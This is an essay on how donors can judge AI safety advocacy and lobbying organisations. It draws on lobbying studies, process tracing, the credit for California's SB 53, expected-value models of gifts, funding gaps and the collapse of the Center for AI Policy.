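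Other research suggests that interest groups have more influence. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared policy outcomes with the positions of the 30 interest groups with the strongest reputations and the ten industries that lobbied most. *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (Sunlight Foundation, 2014) reports that those positions predicted outcomes much better than public opinion did. Both findings can be true because existing policy already reflects decades of lobbying, so powerful groups can get most of what they want without winning many new policy changes. This is also a reason not to read Baumgartner and colleagues' results as proof that an extra dollar achieves nothing.

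In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), the economist Karam Kang tried to estimate the effect of an extra dollar of lobbying. She identified 538 energy policies in bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008, and tracked each one even when it moved from a failed bill to one still under consideration. Only 45 became law. She then fitted a model in which four industry coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) choose how much to spend for or against each policy, expecting the others to respond.

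On average, all this lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points. Opposing lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of each other's effect, but even a coalition with no rivals would have to spend $3 million or more to change the chance by 1.2 percentage points. The average return on lobbying was still 137% to 152%, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition.

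At that rate, one additional law costs about $250 million. The $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on federal lobbying in 2025 would buy roughly one chance in 800. This calculation assumes that effects scale evenly with spending, and it may not apply to AI. Kang did not include environmental groups as players in her model, so she did not estimate what public-interest lobbying achieves. In her 2015 summary for the London School of Economics, she adds that lobbying may also shape which policies Congress considers, an effect her method doesn't measure. A donor who thinks an AI law would be worth many billions of dollars to the public could still accept odds like these, but couldn't expect to see a result.

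Field experiments avoid the attribution problem because researchers choose at random which lawmakers to contact. Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, worked with an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire and compared the votes of state legislators who were chosen to receive emails with the votes of those who weren't. He called the effect "substantial" and suggested that phone calls might do more, in a conclusion reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009).

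Bergan and Rick Cole later tested phone calls in Michigan. Calls from constituents made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, according to the abstract quoted in Washington Monthly. The effect did not depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was, Bergan (2015) writes in an article for the London School of Economics.

Experts with briefing papers have done worse. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three working lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in person on four bills each, chosen at random from 16. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support.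 Two of these experiments covered just over 200 legislators each, and every legislator received research on one of two budget items, chosen at random. In the last, the lobbyist emailed 96 legislators and did not contact the other 100.

| Experiment | Measure of support | Not briefed | Briefed by lobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | Co-sponsoring the bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Education budget, 2016 | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
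| Education budget, 2017 | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Student aid, 2018 | Tweet | 0% | 0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The tweets are a poor test because almost nobody tweeted, but the veterans' experiment is informative. After adjustment for the mix of bills, the estimated effect was −1.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so a gain of more than about three points is unlikely. Camp and colleagues also conclude that the same information worked when it came from a non-partisan legislative staffer. The evidence for this is weak, because the adjusted effect was 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which could easily be chance.

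The experiments favour organisations that get voters to contact their own representatives over those that send experts to persuade undecided lawmakers. But they don't test help with drafting bills, which is much of the work of AI policy groups. The lobbyists in *The Limits of Lobbying* arrived after others had written the bills, and Camp and colleagues point out that expertise may count for more in drafting. Changing lawmakers' votes also doesn't always change the law. If calls to 20 legislators raise each one's chance of supporting a bill by 12 points, the campaign gains two or three votes, which change the outcome only if the result is that close.

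### Judging the advocate instead of the campaign

Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should mostly evaluate advocates rather than campaigns. They want evaluators to look for what they call strategic capacity, the ability to read a changing political situation, understand the opposition and change course. An evaluator would read the group's work, find out whom policymakers take seriously, and check whether the group helps its allies, for instance by training staff who leave for more prominent organisations. Teles and Schmitt compare this to the work of an intelligence analyst, who has to reach a judgement from sources that are each unreliable. They also want funders to back a wide range of approaches, accept many failures, and judge all their grants together over a long period.

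This advice is appealing for AI policy, where one lucky vote can make a mediocre group look highly effective. Teles repeats the warning in Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, an interview with both men, saying that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success". But the original article draws more on experience than on evidence. Peter Levine, a civic scholar who admired it, wrote in *how to evaluate advocacy* that it was "largely free of data and citations".

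The method needs a long record. Suppose an average advocate wins 30% of campaigns and a very good one wins 45%, and a group has won five of its ten campaigns. That record is about 2.3 times as likely if the group is very good as if it is average, so a donor who began by thinking there was a 30% chance that it was very good should now put the chance at 49%. That is still close to even odds, after ten campaigns that may each have lasted years. Most AI advocacy organisations are only a few years old and have fought two or three major campaigns, so their win rates carry almost no information about skill.

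Funders would have to rely on reputation instead, which Teles and Schmitt admit is hard to learn. A group's rivals for grants may judge it too harshly, its friends may judge it too kindly, and people speak frankly only to those they trust. A grantmaker who has spent years in Washington may be able to correct for this, while a software engineer with $50,000 to give probably can't. Dickens says he isn't qualified to evaluate AI policy organisations but doesn't trust anyone else enough to delegate the job.

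Walton Family Foundation staff members Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King rejected the idea that evaluation must rest on judgement. In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, they described requiring each advocacy group to state beforehand what it would do, what would change as a result, by how much and by when, and how anyone would know. Groups may revise these targets along the way.

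Their own example shows the limits of this approach. The foundation paid for a report on teacher quality and counted media coverage and downloads as outcomes. It also took the education secretary's citation of an earlier report as clear evidence of impact. The citation shows that that report reached him, but he might have favoured the same policy anyway and quoted whichever report was to hand.

Even so, targets written in advance are useful because they stop a group from choosing its measure of success afterwards. They work best alongside a method for testing whether the group caused the change.

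### Contribution analysis and process tracing

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, replaces the question "did this group cause the law?" with "is it reasonable to conclude that the group contributed, and how?" Take a group that says it got protection for whistleblowers into an AI bill. The evaluator goes through six steps:

1. State the claim precisely and list the other possible causes, such as a lawmaker who already wanted the clause.
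2. Write out the chain of events the claim requires. The group proposes the clause, the lawmaker's office adopts it, opponents fail to remove it, and the governor signs the bill.
3. Collect the existing evidence for each link.
4. Write the most plausible account of the group's role and mark its weakest link.
5. Look for new evidence on that link, for example by interviewing the aide who handled the text.
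6. Revise the account, and drop the claim if the evidence goes against it.

The danger is that an evaluator who starts from the group's story will end up with a tidier version of it. Process tracing, a method from political science, guards against this by asking how well each rival explanation predicts a piece of evidence. Its users distinguish four kinds of test:

- In a hoop test, the evidence has to be there if the claim is true. A group that shaped a first draft must have been in contact with its author beforehand. Without such contact the claim is almost dead, but contact alone proves little.
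- In a smoking-gun test, the evidence would be very surprising unless the claim were true, such as a private message in which the lawmaker asks the group for a bill nobody had yet proposed. Its absence does little harm, because most such messages never come to light.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Evidence this good is rare.
- A straw-in-the-wind test shifts the balance only slightly.

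Bayes' rule puts numbers on these differences. Let *P* be the donor's initial probability that the group was decisive, meaning that the law would not have passed without it. Let *a* be the chance of seeing the evidence if the group was decisive, and *b* the chance of seeing it if it was not. The updated probability is:

*P* × *a* ÷ (*P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*)

Suppose the donor starts with a 30% estimate that the group was decisive, then learns that the bill copies the group's draft. Copying might happen 60% of the time if the group was decisive and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The donor's estimate then rises to (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 56%.

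Copied text doesn't prove that an organisation changed policy, because lawmakers who have already decided to act often ask a friendly group for wording. Baumgartner and colleagues found that most lobbying is work with officials who already agree. The table compares copied text with other evidence a donor might find, starting each time from a 30% chance that the organisation changed policy. All the chances are illustrative guesses.

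| Evidence | Chance if decisive | Chance if not | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group publicly claims credit | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| The bill copies the group's draft | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| The author's aide says the office had no plans for a bill until the group proposed one | 30% | 2% | 87% |
| The aide does not say this when asked | 70% | 98% | 23% |
| The office had its own draft before the group made contact | 5% | 50% | 4% |

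A group's own claim barely changes the estimated probability that it was decisive, since groups claim credit whether or not they deserve it. To raise that estimate from 30% to 90%, a donor needs evidence that is 21 times as likely if the group was decisive as if it was not. That usually means testimony or dated documents from somebody with nothing to gain by praising the group.

The initial estimate of the probability that a group changed the policy matters as much as the evidence. For one group among 23 major players, 10% may be a fairer starting estimate than 30%, and the copied draft then raises it only to 25%. Donors should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Three news articles that all quote the group's press officer are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

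### Credit for California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is a good test because it is one of the few AI safety laws in force and many people claim a part in it. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill also written by State Senator Scott Wiener.

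The bill's three official sponsors, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, have the clearest claim to credit. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps to develop a bill and lobbies for it. Dickens cites Encode's co-sponsorship of both bills as part of a good track record. Newsom credited a panel of experts he had set up after the veto, and Anthropic could also claim some credit because it endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it.

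Sponsorship passes the hoop test. The public record listed the three groups as sponsors before anyone knew whether the bill would succeed, so they did not sign on after it had won. But because all three were sponsors, sponsorship cannot show which of them mattered. Nor can it show whether Wiener, who had already fought for SB 1047 and clearly wanted a law, would have gone ahead without them.

The bill's successive versions are better evidence of what shaped it. In early 2025 SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, a few weeks after Newsom's panel published its final report, and said they would put its recommendations into law. This sequence suggests that the panel was the immediate source of the law's central provisions, and it helps explain why Newsom signed this bill after vetoing the previous one. Before the final vote,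 lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits that the sponsors had supported.

The panel existed because of the fight over SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both that bill and SB 53, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored only SB 1047. A donor who counts only laws passed would give the Action Fund no credit for SB 1047, although the failed bill probably did more than anything else to bring the subject to Newsom's attention. Teles and Schmitt make the same point about the Equal Rights Amendment, which failed but led to court rulings that achieved much of its purpose.

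In 2025 OpenAI, which SB 53 regulates, subpoenaed Encode, asking for its communications about the law among other things, according to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A company's interest in a group is better evidence of influence than the group's own publicity. This subpoena is still weak evidence, because it was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk.

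The sponsors almost certainly contributed to SB 53, and Encode's work on both bills gives it a stronger claim than a group that joined late. The public record doesn't show that any one of them was decisive. Dated drafts exchanged between the sponsors and Wiener's office would be better evidence, as would an account from Newsom's staff of what persuaded him to sign. Outsiders can't easily get these, since California's open-records law for the legislature exempts members' correspondence and preliminary drafts. A large donor can ask Encode for its copies of the drafts and for the names of two or three people who opposed the bill.

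How much the law changed is a separate question. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them, so part of its effect was to make existing promises enforceable. But New York's governor also used SB 53 as a model when she negotiated the final form of her state's RAISE Act in December 2025. If the sponsors deserve some credit for the California law, they also deserve a little for New York's.

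### Outputs and outcomes

Most organisations can't point to a law they influenced, so they report their activities. An output is something the organisation itself does, such as publishing a report or holding a meeting. An outcome is a change in what other people do, such as a lawmaker introducing a bill or a company altering its safety tests. ControlAI's count of more than 250 lawmakers briefed is an output. It is useful evidence that the staff work hard and can get appointments, but Camp and colleagues' veteran also had an excellent meeting rate, and a count of briefings doesn't show whether lawmakers did anything differently afterwards.

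ControlAI also has a result that is closer to an outcome. Dickens notes its success in getting British politicians to support its statement on AI risk, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had done so. Signing publicly carries some political risk and makes it safer for other politicians to follow. But it doesn't commit anyone to vote for anything, and some of the signatories were probably already worried about AI. A donor could next look for parliamentary questions, amendments and votes from people who had shown no interest in the subject before ControlAI met them.

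In the Firetail interview, Teles calls figures such as downloads and retweets "vanity metrics", and he worries that groups will focus on improving whatever their funders measure. A donor who rewards briefings, for example, will get more of them, perhaps with the lawmakers who are easiest to meet. Dickens says that PauseAI US's lobbying has had some early successes, but that he finds it hard to judge how important they are.

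ControlAI or a similar group could test its briefings cheaply. If it planned to meet 200 legislators over a year, it could choose 100 at random to meet in the first six months, ask all 200 to sign its statement, and then compare the two halves. If 20 of those briefed had signed and 5 of the others, the meetings would have produced about 15 of the 20 signatures. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because legislators talk to one another, but it would still be better evidence than the total number of signatures.

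Published evaluations of advocacy organisations depend heavily on how much credit the evaluator gives the organisation for a policy change. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, estimated in its 2018 climate report that past campaigns by the Clean Air Task Force, a US policy group, had prevented carbon emissions at a cost of roughly a dollar a tonne. To make such an estimate, an evaluator multiplies the emissions a policy avoided by the group's assumed share of the credit, then divides the group's spending by the result. If a $10 million campaign helped to pass a law that avoids 100 million tonnes, the cost is $1 a tonne with a 10% share of the credit and $10 a tonne with a 1% share.

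Evidence is rarely good enough to tell whether an organisation's influence on a policy was 10% or 1%. Climate evaluators can at least measure emissions, but evaluators of an AI law also have to guess how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. A precise cost-effectiveness figure for an AI advocacy organisation should therefore make a donor more suspicious.

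## Estimating what the next gift would achieve

A group's record is useful to a donor mainly as a guide to what more money would do. A group that helped pass one law may already have all the money it can use, or its next bill may have no chance. The donor therefore needs to estimate how much the gift would change the odds of a good outcome, and how much that outcome would be worth. Most people who make such estimates multiply a few rough guesses together.

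### An invented example

Suppose a 501(c)(4) with a budget of $3 million is lobbying for an AI safety bill, and a donor is thinking of giving it $500,000. The group, the bill and all the figures are invented.

1. The donor thinks the bill has a 20% chance of passing without the group and a 25% chance with it. The group's $3 million therefore buys 5 percentage points, or one point for every $600,000. Evidence of past influence, from process tracing for example, can inform this guess.
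2. The donor expects other funders to give $200,000 less because of the gift. Funding displacement is then 40%, and the group ends up $300,000 better off.
3. At $600,000 a point, $300,000 adds 0.5 points. The donor has paid $500,000 for half a point, which is $1 million a point.
4. The donor sees a one-in-ten chance that the gift backfires, perhaps by provoking opponents, and lowers the bill's chance by 2 points instead of raising it. The expected gain falls to 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.25 points, at $2 million a point.

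In general, for a gift *G*, a displaced share *d*, an effect of *m* points per dollar, a chance of backfire *h* and a loss of *L* points if it happens:

expected gain = (1 − *h*) × *G* × (1 − *d*) × *m* − *h* × *L*

The value of *m* in this example is an average over the whole budget, but the gift pays for whatever the group does next. Groups usually do their most promising work first, so an extra dollar tends to achieve less than the average one. The study of the 2009 US climate bill found diminishing returns to lobbying on both sides, according to emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In *The Flood*, a 2026 essay on AI money in Washington, Anton Leicht argues that extra money adds little once a group has found a message that works and politicians willing to repeat it. Very small groups can be an exception, since a first full-time lobbyist may achieve more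 than all the group's earlier volunteers did.

If the next dollar achieves half as much as the average one, a successful gift adds 0.25 points instead of 0.5. The expected gain then drops to 0.025 points, and the cost per point rises from $2 million to $20 million. The cost rises tenfold because the possible harm stays the same size and nearly cancels the smaller benefit.

### Which guess matters most

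The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Pessimistic value | Expected gain (points) | Optimistic value | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points added by the whole budget | 5 | 1 | −0.11 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Share of the gift displaced | 40% | 80% | −0.05 | 0% | 0.55 |
| Effect of the next dollar, compared with the average | 100% | 50% | 0.03 | 150% | 0.48 |
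| Chance of backfire | 10% | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Points lost in a backfire | 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The estimate depends most on the effect of the budget, which is also the input the donor has the least evidence for. A donor who credits this group with 5 points for $3 million assumes it is at least four times as effective as the unopposed energy lobby in Kang's study, which would gain at most 1.2 points for the same money. At Kang's rate, a gift that worked would add only 0.12 points, and the one-in-ten risk of losing 2 points would make the gift harmful on average.

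A published estimate for a real campaign has the same weakness. Eric Neyman, an AI safety researcher, estimated what donations would do for Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, in his run for Congress. Neyman multiplied the chance of a close race, the number of votes needed to swing it and the cost of winning a vote, which he put at $300. Dickens (2025) rebuilt the model in *Epistemic Spot Check*, using ranges instead of single guesses. Neyman gave a 50% chance that a one-point shift would cost between about $49,000 and $210,000. Dickens's equivalent range was wider, from $36,000 to $380,000.

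Dickens's range for the cost of a vote spanned a factor of ten, which accounted for most of that uncertainty. He thought another five to ten hours of reading would narrow it. He called two other inputs, the bonus for giving early and the discount for provoking the other side to spend more, "completely made up". Checking which inputs cause the most uncertainty is probably the best use of a model like this, because it shows the donor which question to research next.

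### What the policy is worth

A price per point is useful only if the donor has some idea what a point is worth. If the invented bill would bring the public $10 billion of benefits, 0.25 points are worth $25 million, fifty times the gift. emLab reports that all the lobbying on the 2009 climate bill lowered its chance of passing by 13 points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. That implies the bill was worth about $460 billion, or $4.6 billion a point. No comparable figure exists for an AI law, so the donor has to guess one.

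The value also depends on how long the law lasts and whether it would have passed later anyway. In US state referendums since 1900, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. A narrow win can therefore matter for decades. The effect may be shorter for AI laws, because changes in the technology could make them obsolete within a few years.

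The policy might also do harm. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 70% chance that the invented law brings $10 billion of benefits and a 30% chance that it costs $10 billion, perhaps because it blocks a better law. Its expected value is then $4 billion, and the 0.25 points are worth $10 million instead of $25 million. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the gift has an expected value of zero. If the chance of a good outcome is only 40%, the gift does $5 million of expected harm, and a more effective group would do more harm.

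Advocates for AI safety have already split this way over one bill. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made a version of the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law, but also overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements attacking Trahan over it. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the safety gains were real. Two donors could agree on how much influence the group had and still disagree on whether a gift to it did good or harm.

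### Displacement and real funding gaps

When a gift displaces another donor's money, that donor still has the money to use. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a report for Founders Pledge, gives the example of a charity that can use $100 and has a rich benefactor who will supply whatever it lacks. If someone else gives $50, the charity still ends up with $100 and the benefactor has $50 left over. The real effect of the gift is whatever the benefactor does with that $50.

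In the invented example, the other funders have $200,000 to spend elsewhere. If they give it to a group half as cost-effective, it does as much good as another 0.17 points, so step 3 underestimated the gift's value. Step 3 was right if the donor expects them to waste the money. Displacement therefore matters less the more the donor trusts the other funders to spend well.

Flynn-Do first assumes that all funders agree on which charities are best and share one budget. Any outside gift to a charity they would have funded anyway is then worth as much as a gift to the best project they had left unfunded. But he notes that funders disagree, some hear of charities that others don't, and some refuse to supply a group's whole budget. In these cases, an outside gift can attract other funders' money instead of displacing it.

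Matching offers are an obvious way for a gift to attract more money. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match 2025 donations to MIRI up to $1.3 million and to Palisade Research up to $900,000. A donor who gave $10,000 could bring in another $10,000. But if the fund would otherwise have given that money to other AI safety groups, the match mainly changed which group received it.

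Displacement also depends on timing. A gift that arrives a month before a foundation decides on its grant may well reduce that grant, while one that arrives just after can't reduce the foundation's funding before the next renewal. A donor can ask a group when its main funders decide on their grants and whether they look at its other income.

Several checks help to show whether a group has a real funding gap:

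- Months of reserves: the group's cash divided by its monthly spending. A group that spends $3 million a year and has $1.5 million in the bank can last six months.
- What the next $100,000 buys. A useful answer compares two budgets, one with the money and one without it. "A second lobbyist from March" is a better answer than "growth".
- Minimum gifts. A group that turns away anything under $100,000, as ControlAI did in spring 2026, has no gap that a smaller donor can fill alone.
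- Large grants already made. The big funders publish many of their grants, but a grant may cover several years or only one project.

A well-funded group can still have one part that is short of money. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation told Dickens that its political action committee depended on small donors, regardless of the group's other finances, because the law caps each gift.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, sorts groups by how much more money they could use: under about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more than that. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants three times, puts the Center for AI Safety in the top band and Encode in the middle one. He thinks very highly of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, but says it needs no money for now, so its quality alone is not a reason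 to give to it now.

Mowshowitz also warns donors against giving only to groups that would otherwise have to stop something important. Doing so rewards groups that put their best work at risk and punishes those that keep sensible reserves. He would accept some overfunding because it frees staff from fundraising. This is a good reason not to penalise a group for having six months of savings, but a weaker reason to give to one that has three years' worth.

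Any estimate of displacement made in 2025 needs redoing. *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026* (Kling, 2026) reports an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together intend to give away about $37 billion more a year. Even a tiny share of that could fill the gaps in AI advocacy. But most of the Anthropic employees' money won't be available until spring 2027. A group with three months of reserves in December 2026 could run out before then, so a gift may keep it operating. For a group with eighteen months of reserves, the same gift may only replace money it would soon have received anyway.

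### How advocacy money backfires

Political gifts can provoke opponents to spend more. If each extra dollar draws fifty cents of equally effective spending against the bill, it achieves half as much as the donor expected. Neyman applied a 10% discount for this in his model. Dickens thought that was too low but had no evidence for a better figure. In Bores's primary, groups for and against AI rules later spent millions, and the early favourite, Micah Lasher, won.

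Leicht thinks the damage went beyond one race. He says the spending made AI look like a dangerous subject, and that congressional leaders began encouraging members not to take a position on it. He adds that opponents don't have to match a campaign's spending to defeat it, especially when the money comes from a few closely linked groups that are easy to attack. He wants donors to fund a wider range of groups, including some that speak to Republicans or to candidates friendly to the technology industry. This is one observer's view, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the spending from politicians' ordinary caution.

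In *This Moment in Climate Action*, a Founders Pledge report, Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that climate advocates have already made this kind of mistake by investing too little outside their progressive base and overestimating support for their policies. The same concern explains why Mowshowitz recommends the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the political right. One of its scholars, Dean Ball, was perhaps the most important opponent of SB 1047, but Mowshowitz values the group because it can talk to Republicans in their own terms. He also recommends Encode, while warning that youth organisations tend to drift to the left.

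It is easy to leave the harm from polarisation out of an estimate because it falls on other bills and other groups. Suppose a campaign raises one bill's chance of passing by 0.5 percentage points but makes AI safety a partisan cause, which lowers the chances of three later bills of equal value by 0.2 points each. A donor who judges the campaign only by the first bill will count it as a success, although it has done slightly more harm than good.

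Groups can also lose the trust of the people they need to persuade. One commenter on Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) called donations to PauseAI US, Dickens's main choice, "net-negative" and thought the group too prone to risky actions. The commenter also said that its sister organisation, PauseAI Global, had made inaccurate claims that would lead anyone with some knowledge of cybersecurity to dismiss the rest of its case. PauseAI Global corrected the claims when the commenter complained. This is one critic's opinion, but a donor can easily test the concern by asking a specialist to read a group's material.

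Some evaluators include the risk of harm in their models. Giving Green, which advises donors on climate charities, estimated that activism could remove a tonne of carbon dioxide for about $0.15. Its results ranged from removing a tonne for $0.07 to adding a tonne for every $1.04 spent. It considered the harmful scenarios highly unlikely.

### Two donor guides compared

Dickens and Mowshowitz both published guides to giving in late 2025, and both reason mostly in words. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens first sets aside groups that seem vague about the risk of extinction, because he wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe. He then looks for useful work that nobody else is doing. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US because it organised protests and letter-writing campaigns that he thought no other suitable American group was running, and because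 no grantmaker supported it.

Dickens prefers political lobbying to protest in principle, but he trusts his judgement of protest more because he had reviewed the research on it himself, whereas most information about lobbying comes from the lobbyists. He admits that the best studies cover nationwide protests and that he found no good evidence on small ones like PauseAI's.

Mowshowitz covers dozens of groups and gives each a confidence level. He puts much more weight on people's track records and on what he has learned in private. For instance, he writes that the policy world would be "a lot worse" without the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, and that some of their achievements are not public. He also says he had too little time to investigate most applicants seriously, and he tells readers to fund only groups whose policies they agree with.

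In their guides, Mowshowitz and Dickens both rate MIRI and Palisade highly and think well of Encode's record. They differ most over groups that work quietly with people in power. Mowshowitz has high confidence in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which writes research for officials and has good Republican contacts. Dickens is less enthusiastic about policy research, because he thinks most groups choose topics novel enough to publish over ones that would prevent extinction. The Foundation for American Innovation would almost certainly fail his test of putting extinction risk first.

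Dickens and Mowshowitz also draw different lessons from a group's lack of funding. Dickens thinks the absence of grantmakers makes a gift to PauseAI US more valuable, because it doesn't displace anyone else's money. Mowshowitz warns that the obvious opportunities still short of money are the ones other funders have looked at and passed over. He advises donors to look for groups where they know why others haven't given, ideally because the others haven't heard of the group. PauseAI US is well known in the field, so his warning applies to it. A donor should treat the missing grants as a bad sign unless they accept Dickens's view that most large funders dislike advocacy about extinction, which would make the lack of funding an opportunity.

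For most donors, Dickens's guide is the better model because they can follow his reasoning and see where they disagree. Mowshowitz probably knows more about what happens in Washington, but readers have to take much of what he says on trust. Dickens's approach is weaker in that it favours groups whose work outsiders can see, and some of the most effective lobbying may happen in private.

### Published models for advocacy charities

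Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, explained some of its rough calculations in *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025). None of them concerns AI, but one covers a group that campaigned for companies to treat chickens better. Staff estimated that the group's victories affected 34 million animals alive at any time. They gave the group 80% of the credit for national victories and 10% for global ones, then reduced the figure further because companies often need more pressure before they keep their promises. These judgements about credit lowered the estimate by 84%, to 5.4 million animals for $1 million of spending.

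Another calculation assesses a grant for a cheaper way to find lead in paint. Open Philanthropy wants each dollar in this area to do as much good as giving about $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and it estimated about $6,500 for each dollar of this grant. The grant still met that standard when staff moved any single guess to the pessimistic end of its range. But several guesses could be wrong at once, and setting every guess that has a published range to its pessimistic end lowers the result to about $530, roughly a quarter of the standard.

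Founders Pledge no longer tries to calculate absolute figures for charities that work on long-term risks, including AI. It used to score them in "Petrov points". One point meant improving the value of the whole future by a hundred-millionth of a percent per million dollars. Its *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* says these scores were slow to produce, hard to explain and "irreducibly subjective".

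Its researchers now compare charities in pairs and decide which is better, based on features they believe make a charity more effective. They turn the results into ratings with the Elo system from chess. A new charity starts at 1,000 points, and each comparison changes a rating by up to 32 points, with larger changes for more surprising results. A lead of 200 points counts as ten times the impact.

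Comparing two groups is easier than putting a number on either, but it is doubtful that ratings built from such comparisons can be converted into impact. Under the standard chess formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% against them. Applied to charities, a rating gap reflects how reliably one beats another, but the donor wants to know how much better it is. A charity that was clearly but only slightly better would win every comparison and could end up with a rating that implied ten times the impact.

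The choice of features also matters. In Founders Pledge's worked example, an invented group that briefs the US government ranks above an invented vaccine laboratory, partly because advocacy uses the government's resources. Someone sceptical of lobbying could reverse that result. Founders Pledge keeps its actual ratings confidential, so outsiders can use only the method. A donor could pick one familiar group as a benchmark and ask whether each candidate would make better use of the next $100,000.

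### Whether the numbers help

Critics say these estimates look more exact than they are. Flynn-Do warned that his figures for fundraising charities could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, so he published only broad categories. Those charities can at least count the money they raise. An estimate for an AI lobbying group could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, or wrong about whether the group does good or harm.

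The inputs can also hide value judgements. A donor who values preventing human extinction at $1,000 trillion can justify spending $1 billion to lower the risk by one in a million. Another who counts only people alive today may use a much smaller value, and evidence about lobbying cannot resolve that disagreement. Founders Pledge says that very large values make it easy to justify almost any project with a tiny chance of success, which encourages people to reason towards the answer they want. It also worries that relying on numbers favours work that is easy to quantify.

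The usual reply is that donors who avoid numbers make the same guesses without stating them. Anyone who gives $500,000 to a lobbying group is assuming that it will do more good there than elsewhere. People can also disagree widely without noticing when they use the same words. Founders Pledge cites research in which people took "a real possibility" to mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. Dickens could challenge Neyman's 10% discount because Neyman had written it down. Some informal donor advice claims that certain political gifts do five times as much good as the best 501(c)(4)s, but it doesn't include the calculation, so nobody can challenge the assumptions behind it in the same way.

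Donors should state their guesses, but doing so doesn't make the final figure reliable. Open Philanthropy weighs its calculations alongside a group's leadership, record and strategy, and Animal Charity Evaluators' *Evaluation Criteria* pairs its cost-effectiveness estimates with a separate analysis of each charity's plan for achieving change. A twofold or threefold difference in estimated cost-effectiveness between AI advocacy groups is too small to act on. A donor has a reason to prefer one group if it looks thirty times better than another and still looks better when its least certain input is set to the pessimistic end of its range.

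## Why the Center for AI Policy lost its funding

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) in Washington that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI systems. It opened in June 2023 and stopped most of its work two years later, when it could no longer pay its staff. Such funding decisions usually stay private, but CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published several of the rejection letters in a seven-post series criticising the funders. Tristan Williams, a research fellow at CAIP, wrote a more self-critical account, *And the need for more AIS [AI safety] advocacy work* (2025). Both men wanted donors to give more to advocacy. Most of what is known about the funders' side comes from letters and conversations that Green-Lowe chose to quote.

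### The Center's record

The Center began with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, according to its launch post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. Most of the volunteers left soon after it made its first professional hires. Green-Lowe, a lawyer it had recruited to write legislation, also ended up managing staff, hiring and fundraising. By January 2025 he had a team of ten, including two lobbyists who covered all 535 members of Congress. The Center needed at least $1.6 million a year, more than 90% of it for salaries and health insurance.

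The Center's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. It would also have given the government emergency powers over an AI system that was escaping human control. The Center did not ask for a halt to AI development, because Green-Lowe found that congressional staff responded to the idea with blank stares and ended the meeting.

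In two years the Center held 406 meetings with congressional staff, ran 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories. Green-Lowe estimated that the Center cost donors about $2 million, or nearly $5,000 a meeting if its other work had no value.

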